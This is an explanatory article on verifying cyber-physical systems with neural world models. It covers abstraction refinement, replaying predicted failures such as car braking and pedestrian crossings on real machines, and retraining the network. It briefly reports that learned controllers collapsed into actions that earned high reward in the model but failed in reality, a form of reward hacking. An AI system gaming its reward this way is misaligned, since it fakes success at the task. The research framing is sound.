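# Replaying counterexamples from neural world models in the real environment to retrain the model

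## What if a counterexample is true of the neural network but not of the world?

Engineers often need to know whether a machine can do something it must never do, such as hit a wall or let a tank overflow. Testing this on the machine is slow and sometimes dangerous, so they test a model instead. Traditionally a person writes the model as equations or a simulator, but a neural network can also learn from recordings to predict what the machine will do next. A computer can then search the network for failures, or try to prove that it has none, without running the machine.

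The network is an approximation, so some of the failures a search finds happen only in the network. One way to deal with these is to replay each predicted failure on the real machine and, if the machine doesn't fail, retrain the network on the recording and search again. Much of this loop's structure comes from hardware and software verification, where a simpler version with one level fewer dates from 2000.

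### Models, specifications and counterexamples

A learned model of a system's behaviour is a function, fitted to data, that maps the present state and an action to the next state, s′ = f(s, a). For a car, the state might be position and speed, and the action the pressure on the brake pedal. For a robot, the state might be a camera image. When f is a neural network, people also call it a world model. To predict more than one step ahead, the network repeatedly takes its own prediction as its next input, so a small early error can grow. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, train robot controllers inside such networks and describe this growing error as a severe constraint on the approach in real-world robotics.

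The real system is whatever the learned model represents. Sometimes that is a physical machine, but in a lot of published work it is a trusted, slow simulator, and the learned model is a surrogate that runs faster. The satellite simulator used in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of satellite behaviour, which is too slow for testing thousands of inputs.

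A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. In the simple form used in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019), each moment up to a time limit has a set of safe states, and a run satisfies the specification if it stays inside the safe set at every moment. A run that leaves the set is a counterexample. Many specifications also come with a robustness value, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the specification and negative when it breaks it, and whose magnitude grows with the margin. For example, one of the satellite requirements is that the pointing error stay below 2 degrees for the whole 24 hours. A run whose worst error is 1.5 degrees scores 0.5, and one whose worst error is 3 degrees scores minus 1.

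Given such a number, a program can search for inputs that make it negative. This search, called falsification, can find failures but can't rule them out. Verification is the more ambitious task of proving that no counterexample exists.

### The loop with two levels

Proofs of that kind are difficult because the number of states can be very large. A circuit with 500 latches, each holding one bit, has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states. The usual solution is to build an abstraction, a coarser model in which each state is a cell that stands for many states of the original, or "concrete", model. The abstraction has a step from one cell to another whenever at least one state in the first cell has a step to at least one state in the second. It therefore allows everything that the concrete model allows, and usually more. If the abstraction cannot fail, neither can the concrete model, at least for specifications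 about all possible runs. But a failure in the abstraction doesn't show whether the concrete model can fail.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gave an automatic way to continue from there. Its small example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the abstraction keeps red as it is and merges green and yellow into one cell, "go". The specification is that the light always returns to red eventually, and the real light satisfies it. But because green is followed by yellow and both are "go", the abstraction has a step from "go" to "go", which it can repeat forever. A model checker (a program that examines every path through a finite model) therefore returns the path red, go, go, go and so on as an abstract counterexample. This counterexample is spurious because no run of the real light matches it.

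The method has three stages:

1. Build a first, coarse abstraction from the conditions that appear in the program.
2. Check it against the specification. If it passes, so does the program. If there is an abstract counterexample, test whether the concrete program has a matching run. If it has one, report it.
3. If there is no matching run, find the shortest opening stretch of the path that the program cannot follow, split the last cell of that stretch so that the path disappears, and go back to the second stage.

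In the traffic light example, the split puts green and yellow back into separate cells, which removes the false counterexample where the light stays on "go" forever. There are generally many ways to split a cell. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that works is NP-hard (in practice, too slow on large problems), so they use a fast rule that works well enough. Because the program has finitely many states, the splitting must eventually stop. For specifications whose counterexamples are simple paths or loops, the method always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, it found a subtle error after three refinements, while two other versions of the same kind of checker could not handle the design.

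### Why a learned model needs another level

The second stage works because the concrete model is the program the engineers wanted to know about, so any counterexample that survives the check against it is a bug in that program.

A trained network can also be the system being abstracted. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to get a smaller network that is easier to analyse, tests any counterexample on the original network, and splits a merged neuron if the original does not share the failure. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) does something comparable for networks that predict a system's next state. It divides the state space into regions, computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that the network (plus some random noise) moves from one region to another,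 and refines the regions where the bounds are too loose to be useful. The resulting controller has a guaranteed probability of meeting the specification. The guarantee is sound but applies only to the network, so the method would give the same guarantee even if the network had learned the wrong physics.

This can matter even when the network has a low test error, as an experiment in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) suggests. A network learned to predict the next 50 states of a system from the first one, with a mean squared error of 0.002 on held-out data. Its typical error was therefore roughly 0.045, less than half the experiment's tolerance of 0.1. A verifier certified 99.03% of the input domain but still found 29 counterexamples with errors above the tolerance. A low average error is compatible with a few bad regions and cannot be used to locate them.

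A search for failures is also likely to end up in those regions, because it looks for states where the network predicts something extreme, and extreme predictions are easy to find where the network is wrong. Robotics researchers have seen the same problem when searching for success. *PlayWorld* (2026) improves robot controllers by having them practice inside a learned world model. Several of its baseline training runs partly collapsed into actions that earned high reward in the model but made no sense in reality. Performance in the model rose while the real success rate fell. I think it is reasonable to expect the same of a search for crashes. The search picks out predictions because they are extreme, so the network's average accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust a predicted crash.

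Mathematics alone can close the gap only when the system's true equations are known. In *Neural Abstractions* (2023), they are available from the start, and the network serves as a simpler stand-in for them. A certifier either proves that the abstraction built on the network covers everything the equations allow, or returns a state where it does not. In the second case, the program samples more states, retrains the network and repeats the check. Nobody has exact equations for a physical car, so its behavior has to be tested by driving it, one run at a time. This adds the real system as a third level below the abstraction and the network, and a counterexample has to pass a test there too.

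### The whole loop

Put together, the loop with three levels goes like this:

1. Run the real system, record what it does, and train the network on the recordings.
2. Build an abstraction of the network.
3. Check the abstraction against the specification. If no path breaks the specification, stop: the network satisfies it. Otherwise take one of the failing paths as an abstract counterexample.
4. Run the network along that path. If the network does not fail, the abstraction was too coarse, so refine it and go back to step 3.
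5. If the network does fail, its run is a network counterexample. Replay it: put the real system into the same starting state, give it the same inputs or the same controller, and record what happens.
6. If the real system fails as well, the replay has confirmed the counterexample. Report a real failure.
7. If the real system does not fail, the replay has refuted the counterexample. Add the recording to the training data, retrain the network, and go back to step 2.

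The response to a counterexample depends on where the fault lies. If the fault is in the abstraction, the abstraction needs refining. If it is in the network, the network needs retraining, and if it is in the real system, an engineer needs to fix the system. It makes sense to run each counterexample through the network first and discard the artefacts of the abstraction, because this takes only computer time, while a replay takes a machine, a place to run it and perhaps someone to stand by.

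Step 7 returns to an earlier point in the process than step 4 does. Refinement doesn't change the network, so everything already proved about it still holds. Retraining produces a different network, with different predictions even at states far from the new data. The old abstraction no longer describes this network, so the proofs have to start again. Two of the steps are also harder than they seem. Noise and imprecise starting states can make it unclear whether a replay has refuted anything, and there is more than one sensible way to collect the new data and train on it.

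### A car, a wall and a dry road

A vehicle starts 50 m from a wall, at a speed between 10 and 25 m/s, and brakes. The specification is that it never hits the wall. A vehicle that starts at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a stops after v²/(2a). The real deceleration on this dry road is 8 m/s² at every speed, so even from 25 m/s the vehicle stops after 39.1 m and cannot hit the wall. The engineers do not know this yet.

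A network takes the speed at which braking begins and returns one deceleration for the whole stop. Its training data ends at 20 m/s. Up to that speed, the network correctly predicts 8 m/s². Above it, the network extrapolates, and its prediction falls to 5 m/s² at 25 m/s.

The first abstraction is the coarsest possible, with a single cell for all speeds from 10 to 25 m/s. It must allow everything the network allows, so a vehicle in this cell can stop anywhere between 6.3 m (the network's shortest stop, from 10 m/s) and 62.5 m (its longest, from 25 m/s). Because the abstraction no longer records which distance goes with which speed, it contains a path that starts at 12 m/s and ends in the wall. Suppose the checker returns this path. In the network, a vehicle starting at 12 m/s stops after 144/16 = 9 m. The path is therefore an artefact of the coarse cell, and the program splits the cell at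 20 m/s.

(This bends the original method a little. Clarke and colleagues would test the path for all the speeds in the cell together, and would find at once that the network does crash from 25 m/s. Fixing the starting speed at 12 m/s keeps the two kinds of error apart.)

After the split, the slower cell is safe because its longest stop, from 20 m/s, takes 25 m. The faster cell still contains a path into the wall, and the checker now returns one that starts at 25 m/s. This path also occurs in the network, where the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 62.5 m to stop, 12.5 m more than it has. The two-level loop would stop here and report that the vehicle crashes.

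The engineers replay the run instead, preferably on an open track with a painted line where the wall would be. The vehicle stops after 39.1 m, 10.9 m before the line, so the counterexample is true of the network but not of the vehicle. Splitting cells could not have removed it, because the abstraction represented the network correctly.

So they record more braking near 25 m/s and retrain. The new network predicts a deceleration of 7.8 m/s² at 25 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of 40.1 m. If its predictions between 20 and 25 m/s stay at or above 7.8 m/s², no path in the new abstraction reaches the wall at 50 m, and the loop ends. The network still overestimates the stopping distance by a metre. If the wall were at 39.5 m, that error would make the network again predict a crash that the real vehicle narrowly avoids. The network has to be more accurate the closer the real system comes to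 breaking the specification.

In the remaining outcome, the replay confirms the failure. This would have happened if the real vehicle had braked from 25 m/s at less than 6.25 m/s², because it would have crossed the line at 50 m. The network's predicted stopping distance of 62.5 m could still have been far from the real one. A confirmed counterexample shows that the failure is real, but the network may have predicted it for a poor reason.

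This counterexample arose because the network's prediction was too pessimistic. If the network had instead overestimated the vehicle's braking, predicting 8 m/s² when the vehicle can only manage 5, it would have shown no crash, and there would have been no counterexample to replay. The loop as described has no step that looks for failures missed in this way.

### How much of this exists

Researchers have built every part of the loop, mostly in separate places.

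The most common arrangement omits the abstraction and searches the learned model directly. Menghi and colleagues' tool ARIsTEO, inspired by the method of Clarke and colleagues, fits a surrogate to a few runs of a compute-intensive simulator, searches the surrogate for a failure, and tries that failure on the simulator. If the failure was spurious, the tool refits the surrogate. Because the surrogate is a numerical approximation, it may miss some of the simulator's behaviors as well as add others. A surrogate without failures therefore doesn't prove that the simulator has none, and Menghi and colleagues don't claim that it does; the tool is meant to find failures with few simulator runs.

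In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) train a neural network to predict the rate at which the state changes, distil the network into a short formula, and search the formula for a failure. The formula only approximates the network, but their method replays its counterexamples on the system under test without first checking them on the network. When a replay refutes a counterexample, the fault may therefore lie with the network or with the distillation. In either case, the program adds the new run to its data, retrains the network from scratch and distils it again. This is simple, and may well be the right choice when the formula is quick to recompute, but it can use a run of the real system on an error that a quick check on the network would have caught.

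Some systems replay counterexamples without retraining the network. The neural falsifier in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tests each counterexample on the actual simulation model and, if it is spurious, removes it from the set of allowed starting points before searching again. This leaves the network's errors in place, so in the braking example, a falsifier that removes 25 m/s will next find 24.9 m/s, where the network makes much the same mistake.

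Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, come closer to the full design, with a learned model that is not a neural network. Their program, LAR, turns recorded runs into sequences of cells and learns from these a Markov chain, which is a table of probabilities for going from one cell to the next. The specification limits how probable a bad state may be. If the chain exceeds the limit, LAR draws fresh runs from the system until a statistical test can decide, with a bounded chance of error, whether the system exceeds it too. If not, LAR looks for the step whose probability the chain overstates the most, splits the cell where it starts, and learns a new chain from all the runs, including the fresh ones. Refinement and retraining happen in one move, so LAR never has to ask which of the two was needed.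 (An older relative, black-box checking, learns a finite automaton of a device and tries the automaton's counterexamples on the device.)

Wang and colleagues treat a clean result from LAR as conditional on the learned chain being correct, and LAR returns that chain along with the verdict. They also tested LAR on a simulator of a water treatment plant, rather than the plant itself, "due to safety concerns".

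That concern applies to any replay of a predicted disaster, and may be part of why physical machines are rare in this literature. Ghosh and colleagues, who use counterexamples to correct a model of a car's vision errors, also work only in a simulator. Amigo and colleagues, however, used a physical humanoid robot. They let a learning algorithm find controllers that exploit errors in their world model, ran these controllers on the robot, and retrained the model on the results, for seven rounds. Their work uses no abstraction or formal specification. They tested predictions of suspiciously high reward, so a search for crashes would miss the kind of error they target.

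As of 4 December 2026, no published system appears to run all three levels on a neural network and a physical machine. One could exist under another name, because the parts come from research communities that use different terms. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) comes closest to a plan for such a system. It proposes a research agenda in which a verifier monitors the world model as the model learns, and can trigger the collection of more data or changes to the model when the safety margin gets too small. The paper appeared in a conference track for blue-sky ideas.

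Size is probably one of the obstacles. Adams and colleagues computed abstractions for networks with up to five hidden layers, each with hundreds of neurons. The humanoid robot's world model has 1.4 billion parameters and predicts camera images.

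## How is a predicted failure replayed on the real system?

To replay a counterexample from the neural network on the real system, engineers need its starting state, its inputs or controller, and the specification it broke. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* represents each counterexample as a starting state, an input signal and the time at which the system becomes unsafe. The real system in that paper is a simulator, so a program only has to load these values and run it. Reproducing each part on a physical machine takes more work.

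Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe in unusual detail how to reproduce a predicted failure on a test track. Their model was an engineered driving simulator rather than a neural network, but the process is much the same for both. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. Three numbers define a test case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

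On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The researchers wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a certain distance, but the equipment could not do this, and triggering it by eye was inaccurate. So they redefined the starting time as a delay after the car begins to move, and someone triggered the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. If a search varies parameters that the equipment cannot control, it finds counterexamples that nobody can replay, so it helps to check what the equipment can do before the search starts.

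The real test also has to use the same specification as the simulation. Here, the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, measured from the car's centre because that was the distance the simulator reported. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the centre and the sides are 0.95 m from it, so the 2.5 m limit leaves a gap of 0.4 m in front but 1.55 m at the side. This is a crude measure of danger, but the researchers used it on the track too, so a disagreement between the two results could not come from a difference in how distance was measured.

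### The same inputs or the same controller

An open-loop replay gives the real system the same inputs at the same times, however the system responds. A closed-loop replay runs the same controller, which reacts to what the real system does. In the braking example, pressing the pedal with a fixed force is open-loop, and an automatic system that presses harder when the car slows too little is closed-loop.

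The choice between replaying recorded commands and letting a controller drive can make a model look better or worse. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small physical car with a simulated copy. When they sent both the same recorded throttle commands, the real car travelled 2.87 m on average and the simulated one 0.87 m further. With the same steering commands, the simulated car turned left too tightly, on a radius 0.81 m smaller than the real 1.79 m, and the two left-turning paths lay 0.58 m apart. When a controller steered each car along a planned route, the paths lay only 0.07 m apart on a straight route and 0.38 m apart on one with sharp turns. The comparison is rough because these routes differed from the paths driven with recorded commands, but the smaller gaps are what one would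 expect if the controller corrected each car's drift and so hid part of the simulator's error.

An open-loop replay can refute the claim that the recorded inputs make the machine fail from a given starting state. It can't show whether the machine is safe with its controller switched on, because the controller might choose other inputs. It can also cause new failures. For example, a car that blindly follows recorded steering commands will eventually leave the road because of small errors that any driver would correct.

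A closed-loop replay can refute the claim that the machine fails under its controller from this starting state. But once the real run departs from the predicted one, the controller picks different inputs, and the rest of the run no longer tests the original prediction. The network's prediction might still be correct for the original inputs. To compare both runs on the same inputs, an engineer can record the inputs the controller chose in the real run and give them to the network afterwards.

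Some replays can be called either open-loop or closed-loop, depending on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kötz and colleagues test a magnet that floats above a coil, with a controller that adjusts the current to hold the magnet at a requested height. They replay a fixed sequence of requested heights, which is open-loop. But the system under test includes a closed loop, because the controller reacts to the magnet's real position throughout.

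### Obstacles to a fair replay

Some starting states are impossible to set up. A search inside a network can propose any combination of numbers within its bounds, including ones the real system never reaches, such as a car moving at full speed with stationary wheels on a road with good grip. Failing to reach a state in a few attempts doesn't prove it unreachable, so the counterexample remains unresolved. Engineers can avoid many of these cases by starting the search only from states the real system has visited. They can also move the start back to an earlier state they know how to set up and check whether the network still predicts a failure from there.

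Some predicted failures go untested because they are hard to reproduce with the available equipment. Fremont and colleagues found a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, but the track equipment made these harder to reproduce, so they chose their failure cases from the main group.

Predicted failures are harder to replay when the world model predicts camera images. Many such models compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next list. Engineers can't put a robot into a latent state directly or measure one with an instrument. They can only arrange a scene, take a picture and let the network compress it. If the search started from a recorded image, they can try to rebuild that scene, but if an optimiser generated the starting numbers, there may be no scene that matches them.

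A matching picture can still leave out something important, such as the weight of a box the robot is about to lift. The weight is then a hidden variable, which affects the outcome but is missing from the model's state. If nobody records it, its effects look like chance. Battery charge is another common hidden variable. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) recharged their small rover whenever its battery fell below 12 volts, and each time had it complete two normal laps before they resumed testing.

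Timing matters because a search often finds failures by changing the inputs quickly, and real motors need time to respond. In Kötz and colleagues' counterexamples, the requested height of the magnet jumps up and down. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) notes that simulators often assume drone motors respond instantly, while measurements on very small drones gave a time constant of about 0.15 seconds. A motor with that time constant completes only about 63% of a change in the first 0.15 seconds, so it can't follow a rapid sequence of commands exactly. The controller may also change. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, one participant said that a driving network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

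Sensor noise affects both the starting state and the judgement of whether the run failed. One of Fremont and colleagues' track runs broke the 2.5 m rule by 6 cm. The car's satellite positioning was accurate to about 2 cm, so the result probably stands. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by metres, which is too inaccurate to detect a 6 cm violation.

The result of a replay can also vary by chance. Fremont and colleagues ran one test case five times, and the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. They ran another case, which the simulator predicted would be unsafe, four times. The first two runs violated the specification and the last two did not. If they had done only the last two, they might have dismissed a real failure as a fault of the simulator.

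If a model gives probabilities, we can calculate how many harmless replays are enough to refute its prediction. Suppose it predicts a failure with probability p. If the model is right and the replays are independent, the probability that n replays are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5, one harmless replay is unsurprising, but five in a row have a probability of 0.5⁵, about 3%. For p = 0.1, five harmless replays have a probability of 59%, so they don't refute the prediction. It takes 29 harmless replays to bring that probability below 5%.

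A threshold of 3% will sometimes reject correct predictions. If a team replays 100 counterexamples five times each, and the model is right to give each a failure probability of 0.5, about three will look refuted because none of their five replays fails. Hidden variables such as temperature make this worse, because five runs on the same cold morning are not independent.

A deterministic network predicts that the failure will happen and gives no probability, so strictly speaking one harmless run contradicts it. But if the real system varies from run to run, the network may have learned only the system's typical behaviour, and engineers need several replays before they can say the failure doesn't occur.

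### Four verdicts

Many published tools need only two verdicts, real and spurious, because their real system is a simulator that can start from any state and repeat a run exactly. For a physical machine, it makes sense to use four:

- **Confirmed**: the real system broke the specification in at least one replay, by more than the measurement error.
- **Refuted**: engineers reproduced the starting state and the inputs or controller closely enough, the runs reached their end, and none broke the specification. There were enough runs that chance is a poor explanation.
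- **Starting state unreachable**: nobody managed to bring the system to the start of the counterexample. There is no recording, so there is nothing to retrain on.
- **Inconclusive**: something else prevented a verdict, such as an aborted run, a result within the measurement error, a poor match with the intended start, or too few runs.

Confirming a predicted failure takes less evidence than refuting one because a single clear failure shows that the real system can fail, though not how often.

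To check whether a replay was close enough to the counterexample, engineers can run the network again from the measured starting state with the recorded inputs. If the network still predicts a failure but the real system stayed safe, the prediction and the real run disagree. If the network now predicts a safe run too, the replay did not reproduce the counterexample, so its safe outcome does not refute the predicted failure.

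People can disagree about what counts as a confirmed failure. The optimiser used by Kötz and colleagues sometimes stops before it finds a proper solution but still returns an input sequence. If that sequence happens to make the real system fail, they call it a fluke, add the run to the training data and leave it out of their success count. This is reasonable for comparing search methods, as they were doing, but an engineer who wants to know whether the system is safe should count the failure.

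### How often predicted failures recur

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 test cases, and about 2% of them broke the specification. They chose seven of the cases for the track. Two were failures (F1 and F2), three were marginal, meaning safe but with failures close by (M1 to M3), and two were safe with only safe cases around them (S1 and S2). The car was a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program. Eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day doing about 25 runs.

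The table gives the robustness value for each of the 23 reported runs. This value is the closest distance to the pedestrian minus 2.5 m, so a negative value means the run broke the specification.

| Test case | Simulated value (m) | Track values (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 |
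| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures (62.5%) were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated-safe cases, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The 62.5% describes how often a failure recurs when the test is repeated, not the share of predicted failures that were real. F1 and F2 each failed at least twice, so both count as confirmed under the verdicts above. The recurrence rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to about 90% if the eight runs are treated as independent.

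The unsafe run of M3 is a missed failure that was hard to foresee from the simulation. M3 had a larger simulated margin than S1, one of the cases the researchers considered robustly safe. M3 was suspicious because small changes to its parameters led to simulated failures. This suggests checking a test case's neighbours as well as its own robustness value, although one run is weak evidence.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes for the mismatch between simulator and track. Positioning errors may have made the car start in a slightly different place, and the person triggering the dummy was imprecise. The simulator modelled the car's physics incompletely. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the real road went slightly uphill. The simulated laser scanner produced sparser data than the real one, and the driving software ran on a different computer,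 which changed its timing. The researchers didn't measure how much each cause contributed.

The researchers attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning, where the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

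In a larger study from October 2026, with a more worrying result, Sohail and colleagues searched for patches of noise that make a rover's neural network steer off the track when added to its camera image. They ran each patch twice in the simulator, then picked 30 that had caused a failure there and 30 that hadn't, and ran each of these once on the physical rover. Pairing each simulated run of these 60 patches with the physical run of the same patch gives 120 pairs. The simulator predicted a failure in 61 pairs, and the rover failed in 58 of them (95%). It predicted a safe run in the other 59, and the rover failed in 28 of them, almost half.

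Both figures need careful interpretation. The rover failed with 43 of the 60 patches, so always predicting failure would have been right 72% of the time. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues say this is why the rover failed sooner than it did in simulation. It might also explain many of the missed failures.

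Both studies could detect missed failures only because they also ran cases that the simulator had predicted to be safe. The basic loop lacks this step, which matters when someone wants to prove that the real system is safe.

Replays with a clear count of both kinds of error are still fairly rare in this area. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and finds that 76% of them try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. It warns that narrowing the gap is not enough to show that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

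### Where the two runs part

The sign of the robustness value determines the verdict, and the difference between the predicted and real values gives a first indication of how wrong the model was. The size of this difference doesn't determine whether the verdict changes. In one run of M2, the simulated and real values differ by 9.6 m, but both are safe. In one run of F2, they differ by only 1.33 m, yet the verdict changes. In one floating magnet example from Kötz and colleagues, the optimiser predicted −2.13 and the real value was −2.014, so the model correctly predicted the failure and closely estimated its size.

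A robustness value is also only as meaningful as its specification. The track run with the lowest value, −0.92 m, did not end in a collision, while the run in which the car hit the dummy had a value of −0.44 m. This can happen because the distance is measured from the car's centre, and a car is longer than it is wide.

The value here depends on one moment of the run, so it can't show where the prediction went wrong. A final outcome can also hide differences during the run. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated vehicle with a real one in a J-turn, a manoeuvre that reverses the vehicle's heading. Both vehicles made the same overall rotation, but the simulated one turned in a burst of about 1.3 seconds, with a peak of 208 degrees per second, while the real one turned almost evenly, with a peak of 40 degrees per second.

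Small errors can accumulate over a prediction, because the network builds each step on the one before. Looking for the first step where the predicted and recorded states differ by more than a tolerance therefore often gives the wrong point of divergence, even with a sensible tolerance such as the spread between repeated runs of the real system. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 m/s and the network overestimates the change in speed by 0.05 m/s at every step. If these errors simply add up, the difference passes the tolerance at the fifth step, although the network added no more error there than at any earlier step.

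It is better to restart the network from the recorded state at every step. If s_t is the recorded state and a_t the recorded input at step t, the error of that single prediction is

e_t = |s_{t+1} − f(s_t, a_t)|.

Measurement noise aside, the network first mispredicts the real system at the first step where e_t exceeds the single-step tolerance. In the example above, the error is the same at every step, which suggests a general bias rather than errors confined to one region. The method also works for closed-loop replays because it uses the controller's actual inputs, but it requires measurements of every state variable. For a model with latent states, engineers have to compare predicted and recorded images, or compressed versions of them.

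If the real car does the right thing half a second late, a step-by-step comparison with the simulation gives a large error throughout. Fremont and colleagues therefore used the Skorokhod distance, which allows one run to shift in time relative to the other but counts the shift as part of the distance. Two otherwise identical runs have a distance of 1 if they differ by 1 m at one point or if one starts 1 second late. The researchers extracted the parameters the equipment had actually produced in four track runs, then simulated each run five more times. The average distance was between 5 and 11 between track and simulation, and between 1 and 4 among the repeated simulations, so variation in the driving software could not account for most of the difference.

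For a system with several parts, engineers can also find the faulty part by replacing one of them. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco tested a version of their small car that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. It failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it no longer failed in the real runs. The failures hadn't appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean.

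### When the replay is too dangerous

A failed J-turn can roll a vehicle over, so the stunt-driving researchers use simulation to choose the places where a real trial is least risky, and compare the simulator with reality there. This leaves the most dangerous predictions untested. Other researchers try to get closer to the predicted failure by replacing the part that makes it dangerous.

With a soft dummy like the one on the test track, the car, its sensors and the road are all real, but the dummy doesn't react to the car as a person might. The obstacles can also be virtual. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco drew simulated obstacles into the live camera and depth images of their moving car, a method called mixed reality. In the hardest layout, a driving network that used the camera left the road in all five simulated runs, but in none of the five real runs and none of the five with mixed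 reality. The version with the depth sensor failed in four of eight runs both in reality and with mixed reality. When the real car drove with entirely simulated sensor data, the camera network failed in five of five runs and the depth-sensor version in two of eight, much further from the real results. The tests took place indoors with a small car. Mixed reality also doesn't show how the sensors would register a real obstacle, with its reflections and shadows, or what would happen on contact.

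Early abort means stopping the run before any harm occurs. *F4R* (2026), a method for improving robot arms after failures, keeps a person at the emergency stop and ends a run on a timeout, a lost connection or a detected collision. Everything after the stop remains untested, so an aborted run is usually inconclusive unless the failure was already unavoidable. Counting aborted runs as harmless would make the system seem safer than it is, because they are the runs that looked most likely to fail. For example, a car at 10 m/s that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² needs at least 6.25 m to stop. If a safety driver swerves 5 m before an obstacle, braking alone could no longer have prevented the crash, so the replay can count as confirming the failure for a system that only brakes.

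Replaying the failure at a lower speed makes a crash milder, since halving the speed cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. But it also changes the state that the replay is supposed to test. In the braking example, the network was accurate up to 20 m/s and wrong above it, so a replay below that speed would have shown no error.

The safest option is to replay the counterexample in a more detailed simulator, or in several. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each failing test in three simulators and treats a failure as valid if it occurs in all of them. This filters out failures caused by the quirks of any one simulator. It can't filter out failures caused by a mistake that all three share, such as motors that respond instantly, and it may discard a real failure that only one of them models correctly. A failure that occurs in all three is a good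 candidate for replay on the physical machine, which is still needed to confirm it.

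## What data should be collected after a refuted replay, and how is the network retrained?

A refuted replay gives engineers one recording of the real system and the first step that the network mispredicted. Each recorded step is a training example with a state, an input and the state that followed.

The useful part of the recording may be short. Up to that first wrong step, the recording mostly repeats what the network already predicts correctly. After it, the real run diverges from the predicted one, so the recording contains nothing about the states the network wrongly predicted. In the braking example, the only useful data point is that the vehicle braked from 25 m/s at 8 m/s², not at the predicted 5 m/s².

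### Four ways to use the recording

The simplest option is to add the recording to the training data and collect nothing else, as Kötz and colleagues do. This takes no further machine time, but it may correct the network only for the recorded conditions. A flexible network can learn a deceleration of 8 m/s² at 25 m/s and still predict 5.5 m/s² at 24 m/s. At 24 m/s, it then predicts a stopping distance of 52.4 m with the wall 50 m away, so the next search finds almost the same false crash and the engineers need another replay.

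They can also sample around the point of divergence. For the braking vehicle, this means stopping from 21, 22, 23 and 24 m/s as well. In a longer run, they can repeat the recorded inputs up to the step where the network went wrong and vary them from there. Every sample requires running the machine to a state that may be difficult or dangerous to reach. These samples don't cover states further away, where the network may be just as wrong.

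Running more trajectories with the same controller is easier to arrange, because the machine can start from ordinary states. The new data also covers the states the machine will visit most in use. But if the controller seldom brakes from above 20 m/s, a hundred runs may contain only a few relevant stops. The runs also contain only the inputs this controller produces, so they provide little evidence of how the machine would respond to other inputs.

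The last option is to train an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random weights, and collect new data where their predictions disagree. Without data above 20 m/s, five networks might predict anything from 4 to 10 m/s² at 25 m/s, while all predicting about 8 m/s² at lower speeds. This requires five training runs as well as the new recordings, but it can reveal places where the network's predictions are too optimistic, which a search for predicted crashes skips. It misses errors that all five networks share. For example, if every recording comes from a dry road, they may all predict 8 m/s² on a wet one.

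The single-step errors help determine where to collect new data. If they are confined to one region, it makes sense to sample around it, but if the model is biased throughout, the data should be spread widely.

### Focused or spread-out samples

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, measured the effect of this choice for a neural network that finds cars in road images. Their program draws up to three cars on a photographed road, using 14 numbers to control properties such as the background, the cars' positions and the brightness. Because the program places the cars, their positions are already known, and checking the network's answer takes no extra work. With a physical machine, the check requires a replay, which takes much more work.

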